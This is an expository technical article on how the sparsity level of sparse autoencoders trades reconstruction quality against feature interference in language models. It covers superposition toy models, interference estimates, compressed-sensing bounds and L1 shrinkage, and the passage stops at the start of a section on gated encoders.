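# How sparsity in sparse autoencoders trades off reconstruction quality against feature interference in language models

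## What a sparse autoencoder does and how it is measured

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a list of numbers from the middle of the language model and approximates it as a sum of a few fixed vectors, chosen from the thousands or millions it learned in training. Researchers hope that each vector stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or court citations, so that the sum describes what the model represents at that point in the text. They must choose how many vectors the sum may contain, and that number affects both the accuracy of the sum and the meaning of the vectors.

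The method descends from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s as a model of how the visual cortex encodes images. Researchers began using it widely on language models in 2023, when Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*) and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*) both recovered directions that were easier to interpret than single neurons. In 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*) surveyed 138 studies.

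### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the running vector, called the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is an activation vector, $x$, whose length $d$ is fixed by the model's design. Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied two small open models, Pythia-70M, where $d$ is 512, and Pythia-410M, where $d$ is 1,024. Autoencoders are usually applied to the residual stream, because later layers receive all their information about the text through it, but they can also be applied to the separate outputs of attention or the MLP.

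The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space rather than to single entries of $x$, which usually mean little on their own. The more strongly a concept is present, the further the activation lies along its direction. The idea goes back to word vectors. As *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts, the difference between the vectors for "men" and "women" is close to the difference between those for "king" and "queen", as if both pairs differed by one step along a gender direction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the hypothesis a very simple form, in which the activation is the sum of one vector per concept present.

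There is good evidence that language models represent some concepts as linear directions. The claim that they represent all concepts this way is much stronger, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites reported counterexamples in some models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that "this concept is linear" has a definite meaning only when the model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset are specified. A sparse autoencoder is built on the linear representation hypothesis, so if a model stores something as a curve or another shape, the autoencoder has to approximate it with straight directions or leave it in the error.

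### Why researchers looked beyond neurons

Neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. Each neuron has one activation value per token, and it adds that value times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to interpret even though they are the obvious units to read. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small one-layer model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

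The best-known explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Mixed neurons are not enough to prove it, because they can occur without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons might store just two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the layer has room for both, yet each neuron takes part in both features because the neuron axes do not line up with the feature axes.

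Training can also directly reward a neuron for responding to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues imagined a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

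Researchers have recently begun to disagree again about how much neurons mix concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its classic examples of tangled neurons. His preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that this defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons output instead of what makes them fire. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.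 For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but it adds the token "John" in both cases.

These results weaken the case for autoencoders on MLP layers more than the case for them on the residual stream. The residual stream has no neurons of its own. Its coordinates are sums of the outputs of every earlier component, and Cunningham and colleagues saw little reason to expect features to line up with them, so researchers still need a way to find the feature directions there.

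### From activation to reconstruction

Let the autoencoder have $n$ hidden units, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call latents. They keep the word "feature" for the concepts that the language model itself represents. Many earlier papers use "feature" for both, which hides the possibility that a latent matches only part of a feature, or several, or none. The standard autoencoder is two formulas:

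$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i d_i$$

The encoder, given by the first formula, subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation and takes the dot product of the result with each of the $n$ rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which measures how far the activation lies along each row's direction. It then adds a bias for each latent. If the bias is negative, a weak match leaves the total below zero.

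The nonlinearity $\sigma$ turns most of the $n$ numbers into zeros. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty during training pushes more of the numbers to zero. Two later designs also zero some positive values. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values, and JumpReLU zeroes any value below a learned threshold.

The second formula is the decoder. Each latent $i$ has a decoder direction $d_i$, which is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and usually has length one. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, sums the results and adds back the offset to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

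Training adjusts all these weights to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ small while keeping few latents active. It uses no concept labels, and the objective does not measure whether the latents are meaningful. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat recovery of the model's real features as a separate outcome that good reconstruction does not guarantee.

### A two-dimensional example

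*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) places three colours in a plane, which makes a convenient dictionary of three latents for a two-dimensional activation:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

In this example, the encoder and decoder both use these directions, with zero biases and ReLU. For the activation $x$ = (2, 0.3), the dot products are 2.00 for red, −0.74 for green and −1.26 for blue. ReLU leaves $z$ = (2, 0, 0), so one latent is active. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which omits the 0.3 and gives a squared error of 0.09.

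A second active latent could remove that error, since 2.17 × red + 0.35 × green equals (2, 0.3) exactly. This is a better description if the model really wrote some green into the activation, which the one-latent description omits. If the 0.3 came from something else, the two-latent description includes a green component that isn't there and overstates the red.

The example also shows why an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions needs a sparsity rule. The three colour directions sum to zero, so the values (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (12, 10, 10) all give the same reconstruction, and therefore the same reconstruction error. A sparsity rule favours (2, 0, 0) because it has only one active latent.

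### Measuring sparsity and error

Two numbers describe the autoencoder's size and sparsity. In the formulas, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens in a test set and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation.

- **Width**, $n$, is the total number of latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went up to 16 million on GPT-4.
- **L0** is the average number of latents active on a token, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert_0$, where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries of $z$. In a TopK autoencoder it is simply $k$. A sparser autoencoder has a lower L0.

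Two more describe how well it reproduces activations:

- **Normalised MSE** is $\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 \,/\, \mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2$, the squared error divided by the error of always guessing the mean. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than the guess. Some papers call it the fraction of variance unexplained.
- **Variance explained** is 1 minus the normalised MSE.

If the mean activation in the colour example is (0, 0), guessing the mean gives a squared error of 2² + 0.3² = 4.09. The normalised MSE for that one vector is 0.09 / 4.09, or 0.022, so the variance explained is 97.8%.

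Error values from different papers are not always directly comparable, because papers can scale activations differently. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to length one before computing errors, so each token counts about equally. Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations by one shared constant, so long vectors still count more than short ones.

### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

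Normalised MSE treats every direction of error alike, while the language model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Researchers therefore also test what the error does to the model's predictions. The yardstick is next-token cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The procedure, which researchers call splicing, goes as follows:

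1. Run the model on a set of texts and record its cross-entropy, $CE(x)$.
2. Run it again on the same texts, but stop at the chosen layer and pass each token's activation $x$ through the autoencoder.
3. Put $\hat{x}$ in the place of $x$, let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the new cross-entropy, $CE(\hat{x})$.
4. For a baseline, repeat the run with a vector of zeros in place of $x$, which gives $CE(0)$.

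**Delta loss** is the damage done by the swap:

$$\Delta = CE(\hat{x}) - CE(x)$$

**Fraction of loss recovered** compares that damage with the damage from deleting the activation. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$1 - \frac{CE(\hat{x}) - CE(x)}{CE(0) - CE(x)}$$

so that a perfect autoencoder scores 100% and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%. Deleting the residual stream wrecks the model so thoroughly that even poor reconstructions score high.

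Lieberum and colleagues used delta loss as their main measure, over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. Normalised MSE was roughly the same for autoencoders on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream, a difference that squared error alone would not have revealed. They suggest that one attention or MLP output is a small part of what later layers receive, so even a large error in it adds only a small error to the total.

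*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports all these quantities for JumpReLU autoencoders of width 4,096 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts of live latents, which are those that fired at least once on the test set.

| L0 | Mean squared error (not normalised) | Delta loss | Loss recovered | Tokens on which the average live latent fires |
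|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3.34 | 0.579 | 92.2% | 0.7% |
| 38 | 2.62 | 0.365 | 95.1% | 1.2% |
| 626 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 99.9% | 60% |

A delta loss of 0.579 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls to 56% of its original value, since $e^{-0.579}$ = 0.56. This is serious damage, even though the autoencoder recovers 92.2% of the loss. The two figures are consistent because deleting the activation raises cross-entropy by about 7.4, and the unrecovered 7.8% of that is about 0.58.

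Splicing tests the whole autoencoder at once. To measure what a single latent does, a researcher has to keep the reconstruction error out of the result, or the effect of the edit gets mixed up with the damage shown in the table. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the usual remedy, which is to change the latent values from $z$ to $z'$ and insert $x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$ rather than the new reconstruction. This keeps the original activation, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and adds only the change from the edit.

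### The choice of how many latents to activate

More active latents give a better reconstruction, and with 626 of them, swapping in the reconstruction does almost no harm. But a latent that fires on 60% of all tokens is hard to name, and a list of 626 latents is a poor summary of one token. Fewer active latents should be easier to interpret, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *SAEBench* that they often are. Low error at low L0 doesn't prove that an autoencoder is useful, however. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation its own latent, but we would learn nothing from it. L0 also affects which directions an autoencoder learns, so one trained at an L0 of 20 has different latents from one trained at 200. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that strong sparsity forces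 several concepts into one latent.

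## How superposition creates interference between features

Features interfere with one another when their directions overlap. Suppose a language model represents $N$ features. Feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ of length one and a value $f_i$, which is zero when the feature is absent. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the activation is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i w_i$$

The simplest way to read feature $i$ back is to take the dot product of $x$ with $w_i$:

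$$w_i \cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

The sum on the right is the interference, the false signal that other active features add to the readout. It is always zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ perpendicular directions. In superposition $N$ is larger than $d$, so some directions cannot be perpendicular.

The overlaps can be small, however. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) cites a geometric result that the number of directions that fit in $d$ dimensions grows exponentially with $d$ if every pair may overlap by some small fixed amount. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, but with a little interference between each pair. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how often features are active together.

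### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show when features begin to share dimensions. Its input is a list of $N$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $d$ numbers and then tries to restore it:

$$x = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, which can now have any length. The same matrix encodes and decodes the features, so output $i$ is the dot product $w_i \cdot x$ plus a bias, with negative results set to zero. The toy network represents the language model, which compresses features into $d$ numbers. A sparse autoencoder later has to undo this compression by expanding the $d$ numbers into a longer list.

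Training minimises the average of

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss has roughly this form:

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_j\cdot w_i)^2$$

Elhage and colleagues call the first sum feature benefit. A feature that the network leaves out has $w_i = 0$ and adds $I_i$ to the loss, while a feature with a direction of length one adds nothing to this sum. The second sum, interference, penalises every overlap, positive or negative. In this linear network, the benefit of an extra feature never outweighs its interference, so training gives the $d$ most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest.

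The ReLU changes the second sum. If exactly one feature is active, with value 1, the loss becomes

$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot w_i + b_j)^2$$

A negative overlap adds no error, because the ReLU turns the false signal into zero. If the bias is negative enough, it can also cancel the false signal from a small positive overlap.

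These savings are certain only when one feature is active. When several are active, their false signals add up and also distort the readouts of the active features. The average loss weights each case by how often it happens, so as $S$ approaches 1, the loss depends mostly on inputs with at most one active feature.

### Three features in a plane

In the earlier colour example, the red, green and blue directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −0.5. The table below gives the readouts, with no bias, when some of the colours are active at value 1.

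| Active | Activation | Readouts (red, green, blue) | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When only one colour is active, its value is recovered exactly. When two are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1 because each cancels half of the other's value. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that no decoder can tell whether all three colours are active or none are.

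If each of the three colours is active independently with probability $p$, two or more are active together with probability $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$. This happens on about 0.7% of inputs when $p = 0.05$ and on half of them when $p = 0.5$.

The network could instead give two colours perpendicular directions and drop the third. Its best constant guess for the missing colour is the average, $p$, which leaves an average squared error of $p(1-p)$, compared with $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$ for the triangle. At $p = 0.05$ the triangle's error is about twelve times smaller, at 0.004 against 0.048. At $p = 0.5$ it is more than twice as large, at 0.56 against 0.25. The two errors are equal at $p = 1/3$.

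### The change from dedicated to shared directions

The best arrangement in this example jumps from one geometry to another as $p$ passes one third. Elhage and colleagues call such a jump a phase change, and they mapped where it occurs when a network has one dimension for two features. The network can keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and also how often the features were active. At each setting they trained ten networks and discarded the one with the highest loss. The trained networks switched sharply between the three outcomes, at boundaries similar to those the researchers calculated. Each arrangement's loss changes smoothly, but the arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly where the loss curves cross.

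*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* analyzes two features, each either 0 or 1, that are represented in opposite directions. The ReLU readout fails only when both features are active, in which case it outputs 0 for both. When each feature is active with probability $p = 0.05$, the ReLU readout explains about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains only half, however rare the features are. A failed linear test is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing from the activation.

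Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

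The pentagon also shows how a negative bias distorts weak signals. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by +0.31, so the ReLU alone does not remove their interference. The network could lengthen every direction until its squared length is 1.45 and set each bias to −0.45. A single active feature with value 1 would then have an output of 1, and its neighbours would have outputs of 0. But a feature with value 0.5 would have an output of only 0.28, because the bias subtracts the same amount from weak and strong signals.

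Larger toy networks, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 in 20, behaved similarly. The less important features began to share directions first, and the most important kept their own directions longest. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the tidy polygons were partly peculiar to their model. The conditions for sharing also depend on the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a model by Scherlis and colleagues, with a quadratic objective, in which features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. An on/off feature meets this condition if it is active less than about 21% of the time.

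### Noise from many active features

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where nobody can draw the arrangement. Random directions give a useful estimate. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average overlap of zero and a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt d$, positive or negative. If $k$ features are active, each with value 1, the readout of any absent feature collects $k$ such terms. They partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of $k$:

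$$\text{typical interference} \approx \sqrt{k/d}$$

Here $k$ counts the features that the language model has active. The $k$ of a TopK autoencoder counts latents, and its trainer chooses it.

Choosing the directions more carefully would not reduce their average squared overlap much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a lower bound on the total squared overlap of any $N$ directions, which implies an average of at least $(N-d)/(d(N-1))$ per pair. When $N$ is much larger than $d$, this is close to $1/d$, the value for random directions.

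GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. With 32 active features, the typical interference is $\sqrt{32/768}$, or 0.20, compared with a true signal of 1. With 128 active features, it is 0.41. The following table assumes that the model has 10,000 features, that a detector reports a feature whenever its readout exceeds a threshold, and that the interference is normally distributed.

| Active features | Typical interference | Threshold | Absent features reported | Active features missed |
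|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 71 | 0.2 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 128 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 1,090 | 14 |
| 128 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 247 | 40 |

With 32 active features, a threshold of 0.8 detects 27 of them with almost no false positives. With 128, neither threshold separates active features from absent ones well. The lower one detects most of the active features but also almost ten times as many absent ones, and the higher one misses nearly a third of the active features and still gives 247 false positives. The number of stored features, $N$, matters less than the number active at once, $k$. Doubling $N$ would double the false positives but leave the interference on each readout unchanged, whereas quadrupling $k$ doubles that interference.

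### When few active features make the answer unique

The dot product is a crude decoder because it treats each feature as if the others were absent. When red and green are both active with value 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot product gives 0.5 for each. A better decoder finds the smallest set of features whose sum equals the whole activation. The only nonnegative combinations that produce this activation are $(1+c,\ 1+c,\ c)$ for red, green and blue, with $c \ge 0$. The sparsest has $c = 0$, which correctly gives 1 for red and green and 0 for blue. The activation therefore still contained the two values that the dot product got wrong.

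Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers sparse signals from few measurements, gives conditions under which this works. In 2003 David Donoho and Michael Elad proved one that depends only on $\mu$, the largest overlap between any two directions, ignoring its sign. If $x$ is a sum of $k$ features and

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

then no other combination of $k$ or fewer features gives the same $x$. The combination with the smallest total absolute value is also the right one, so a computer can find it without trying every set of features.

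For the three colours, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the condition guarantees only one active feature. Ten thousand random directions in 768 dimensions form about 50 million pairs, and the largest overlap, $\mu$, is about 0.2. The right-hand side is about 3, so the condition guarantees only two active features. Even the best arrangement of 10,000 directions has a $\mu$ of at least 0.035, which would guarantee at most 14 active features.

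This is far stricter than practice requires, because the condition has to cover every combination of features, including one where every active feature overlaps the others by the maximum and all the false signals have the same sign. With 32 active features and $\mu = 0.2$, the interference on one of them could reach 31 × 0.2 = 6.2, six times the true signal. But a typical overlap in this example is 0.036, and the signs are mixed, so the typical interference is only 0.2.

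Requiring every small group of feature directions to be nearly perpendicular, a property called restricted isometry, gives a better guarantee than a condition on the worst pair alone. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that, with this property, sparse optimisation needs a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(N/k)$, where $N$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number active at once. A single linear map that must read every combination accurately needs nearly $k^2$ dimensions. For 10,000 features, going from 32 active ones to 128 raises $k\log(N/k)$ about threefold and $k^2$ sixteenfold.

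Even with unlimited computation, no decoder can guarantee that it will recover every combination of more than 384 active features from a 768-dimensional activation. Two different sets of $k$ features can give the same activation if their $2k$ directions are linearly dependent, as any 769 directions in 768 dimensions must be.

A sparse autoencoder encodes each activation in a single pass rather than by searching, so it can fail on activations that sparse optimisation would decode correctly. It also has to learn the feature directions, which the guarantees assume are known. If the red and green features were always active together in equal amounts, no method could distinguish their two directions from a single direction halfway between them, however much data it had.

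A sparse autoencoder can undo superposition only if the model has few features active at once, because many combinations of features fit the same activation and the sparsity rule selects one with few features. The number of active features depends on the model and the text, and training the autoencoder with a low L0 (the average number of latents active per token) doesn't change it. If the L0 doesn't match that number, some latents can end up mixing several features.

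### Limits on what superposition can save

Elhage and colleagues established most of their results by training networks. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved upper and lower bounds for a similar network in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. In their model, all features are equally important, each is active independently with probability $p$, and their values are positive as often as negative. The network raises each readout to an odd power, such as the cube, instead of applying a ReLU. This also filters interference, since cubing leaves a true signal of 1 unchanged but shrinks a false signal of 0.2 to 0.008.

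Their bounds concern how much squared error the network removes, compared with outputting zeros. Without superposition, the most it can remove is proportional to $pd$. With superposition, the cube, and more than $d^3$ features, the best network removes an amount between these two quantities, up to constant factors:

$$\min(p d^3,\; d\,p^{1/3}) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(p d^3,\; d)$$

When $p$ is below $1/d^3$, both bounds equal $pd^3$, so superposition is better by a factor of about $d^2$. In a network with ten dimensions, that factor would be about 100 for features active on fewer than one input in a thousand. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also optimised networks with 10 and 15 dimensions and 6,000 features, and the results matched the theory when features were very rare. For more common features, the two bounds differ, and the size of the gain is still unknown.

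The upper limit of $d$ requires an extra condition on the feature values, which normally distributed values satisfy. The total signal in an input grows with the number of active features, but the network can recover only an amount proportional to $d$. If the active features greatly outnumber the dimensions, the network loses most of the signal. The proof compares the network with the best possible decoder, so this limit does not come from the unusual choice of a power function.

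### Features that occur together

The estimates so far assume that features are active independently. In text they usually aren't, and interference can then be useful. For example, a network might represent two words that always appear together in a single dimension, with each word's direction equal to $1/\sqrt2$. When both words are present with value 1, the activation is $\sqrt2$ and the readout for each word is exactly 1. Half of that readout comes from the word itself and half from the other word. No ReLU is needed, and removing the interference would make the readout worse. The readouts are wrong only if one word appears without the other, in which case both are 0.5.

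Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this effect on real word statistics. They recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to compress these lists. With a bottleneck of 200 dimensions, related words such as sports terms or proper names formed clusters. At 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, restored them.

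The penalty matters because the two ways of handling interference need different total squared weights. Filtering interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length about one for each of the $N$ features, so the squared lengths add up to about $N$. If the features' values vary together along only $d$ directions, a network can use these correlations to reconstruct them with squared lengths that add up to $d$.

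The months of the year formed a circle in the network with 1,000 dimensions, and seasonal words pointed towards the months they occur with. "December" therefore helped to reconstruct "Christmas", but if all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" cancelled. Researchers have seen similar clusters and circles in language models, although the older account of superposition predicted that directions would be spread as far apart as possible. Prieto and colleagues showed that correlation can produce such shapes in a small autoencoder trained on words, but they may form in language models for other reasons.

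When features are correlated, the $\sqrt{k/d}$ estimate can overstate or understate the harm from interference. Interference between features that are active together may be helpful. But the false signal on a related feature that is absent can be larger than the estimate, and the network still needs its ReLU and a negative bias to suppress it. Correlation also makes the goal of an autoencoder less clear, since a large overlap between two directions may be part of how the model represents a relationship between the concepts.

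### The challenge from readable neurons

Researchers took up superposition largely because it explained polysemantic neurons, but the neuron studies of late 2026 challenge that explanation. Cammarata revisited InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. When he added later architectural improvements without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combinations of unrelated ones. In the toy model, by contrast, a network with too few dimensions packs unrelated features together if they are rare enough.

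Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that most apparent mixing in language models comes from neurons that start detecting additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had one dominant role, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

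If these findings hold up, polysemantic neurons are poor evidence for superposition. Researchers studying an MLP layer could also interpret many of its neurons directly, without choosing a sparsity level.

Neurons' outputs can interfere with one another in the residual stream even if every neuron has a single clear meaning. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and its residual stream has 1,600 dimensions. Each neuron has one output vector, so there are 192 vectors per dimension. Many of these vectors must overlap, and a later layer reading one of them could pick up others. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, but this finding concerns one neuron's output and doesn't show how much the outputs of different neurons interfere. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly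 the same meaning across most layers, which fits the assumption that concepts have stable directions in the residual stream.

Even when only a small share of a model's neurons is active, the number of active neurons can be large. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers, which it uses selectively for each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, an average of about 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. Many of these neurons may write related vectors or have only small effects, so the figure is not a count of active features.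 But interference grows with the number of features active at once, and a small share of a very large network can still include too many for a simple readout to separate.

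## How training enforces sparsity

The encoder's dot products pick up interference as well as real features, so an autoencoder needs a rule that sets most of them to zero. The most direct rule would charge a fixed price $\lambda$ for every active latent:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_0$$

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the loss responds to a tiny change in it, but a tiny change almost never alters the number of active latents. A latent counts as one whether its value is 0.3 or 0.29. A penalty on this count therefore has zero gradient almost everywhere and gives no information about which latents to switch off. Researchers have found several ways around this problem, each with side effects.

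### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Early autoencoders for language models, including those of Bricken and colleagues, used the sum of the latent values in place of the count:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The L1 penalty has the same slope, $\lambda$, for every active latent, so it pushes all their activations towards zero during training. The ReLU outputs exactly zero for any latent whose pre-activation is zero or negative.

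Unfortunately, the push also acts on latents that should stay active. Suppose an activation contains one feature, with value $a$, and one latent has exactly that feature's direction. If the latent's value is $z$, the loss is

$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$$

For a feature with true value $a$ and estimated value $z \ge 0$, the loss $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ has derivative $-2(a-z)+\lambda$, which is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the autoencoder estimates a true value of 1 as 0.8, and anything below 0.2 as zero. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage.

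A penalty on the count would not cause it. In the same example, keeping the latent costs $\lambda$ and dropping it costs $a^2$, so the best choice is to keep the latent at its full value whenever $a^2 > \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.04$, the cut-off is again 0.2, but the readings differ:

| True value | Reading with L1 penalty, λ = 0.4 | Reading with L0 penalty, λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
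| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3 |

The L1 penalty lowers every active latent by the same amount, so the weakest latents lose the largest share of their activation. If the reduction is 0.2, a latent that would have had an activation of 0.3 loses two thirds of it. Raising $\lambda$ to make the autoencoder sparser also increases this shrinkage.

The L1 penalty has a loophole as well. The reconstruction depends only on the products $z_i d_i$, so halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder direction leaves it unchanged. The same latents stay active, but the penalty falls by half. Training could repeat this indefinitely and drive the penalty towards zero without making the autoencoder any sparser. Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one. Anthropic researchers introduced an alternative in April 2024,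 which is to include the length in the penalty:

$$\lambda\sum_i z_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

Rescaling no longer changes the penalty, so the directions can have any length.

### How much of the damage is shrinkage

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage as the factor $\gamma$ by which an autoencoder's reconstructions are too large or too small overall. In the one-feature example, $\gamma$ is 0.8. For ReLU autoencoders trained on a one-layer language model, $\gamma$ was below 1 and fell further as $\lambda$ rose.

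Gao and colleagues tested how much reconstruction would improve without shrinkage, the encoder's underestimate of the active latents' values. They ran the encoder, then froze the decoder and the set of active latents. They adjusted only the values of those latents, keeping them positive, to minimise the squared error. In ReLU autoencoders, the best values tended to be higher than the encoder's, as expected from shrinkage. In TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty, the corrections were smaller and went up about as much as down. The procedure reduced the error of both kinds but closed only part of the gap between them.

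The rest of the gap must come from which latents are active or from the decoder directions, since the procedure changed neither. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found similar evidence when they froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained ReLU autoencoder and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement they had obtained with a new kind of encoder. The L1 penalty apparently also leads training to worse directions, which correcting the values afterward cannot fix.

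### Gated encoders

The new encoder separates two jobs that a ReLU does together: deciding whether a latent is active and estimating its value. A gated encoder computes a gate score and a magnitude for each latent:

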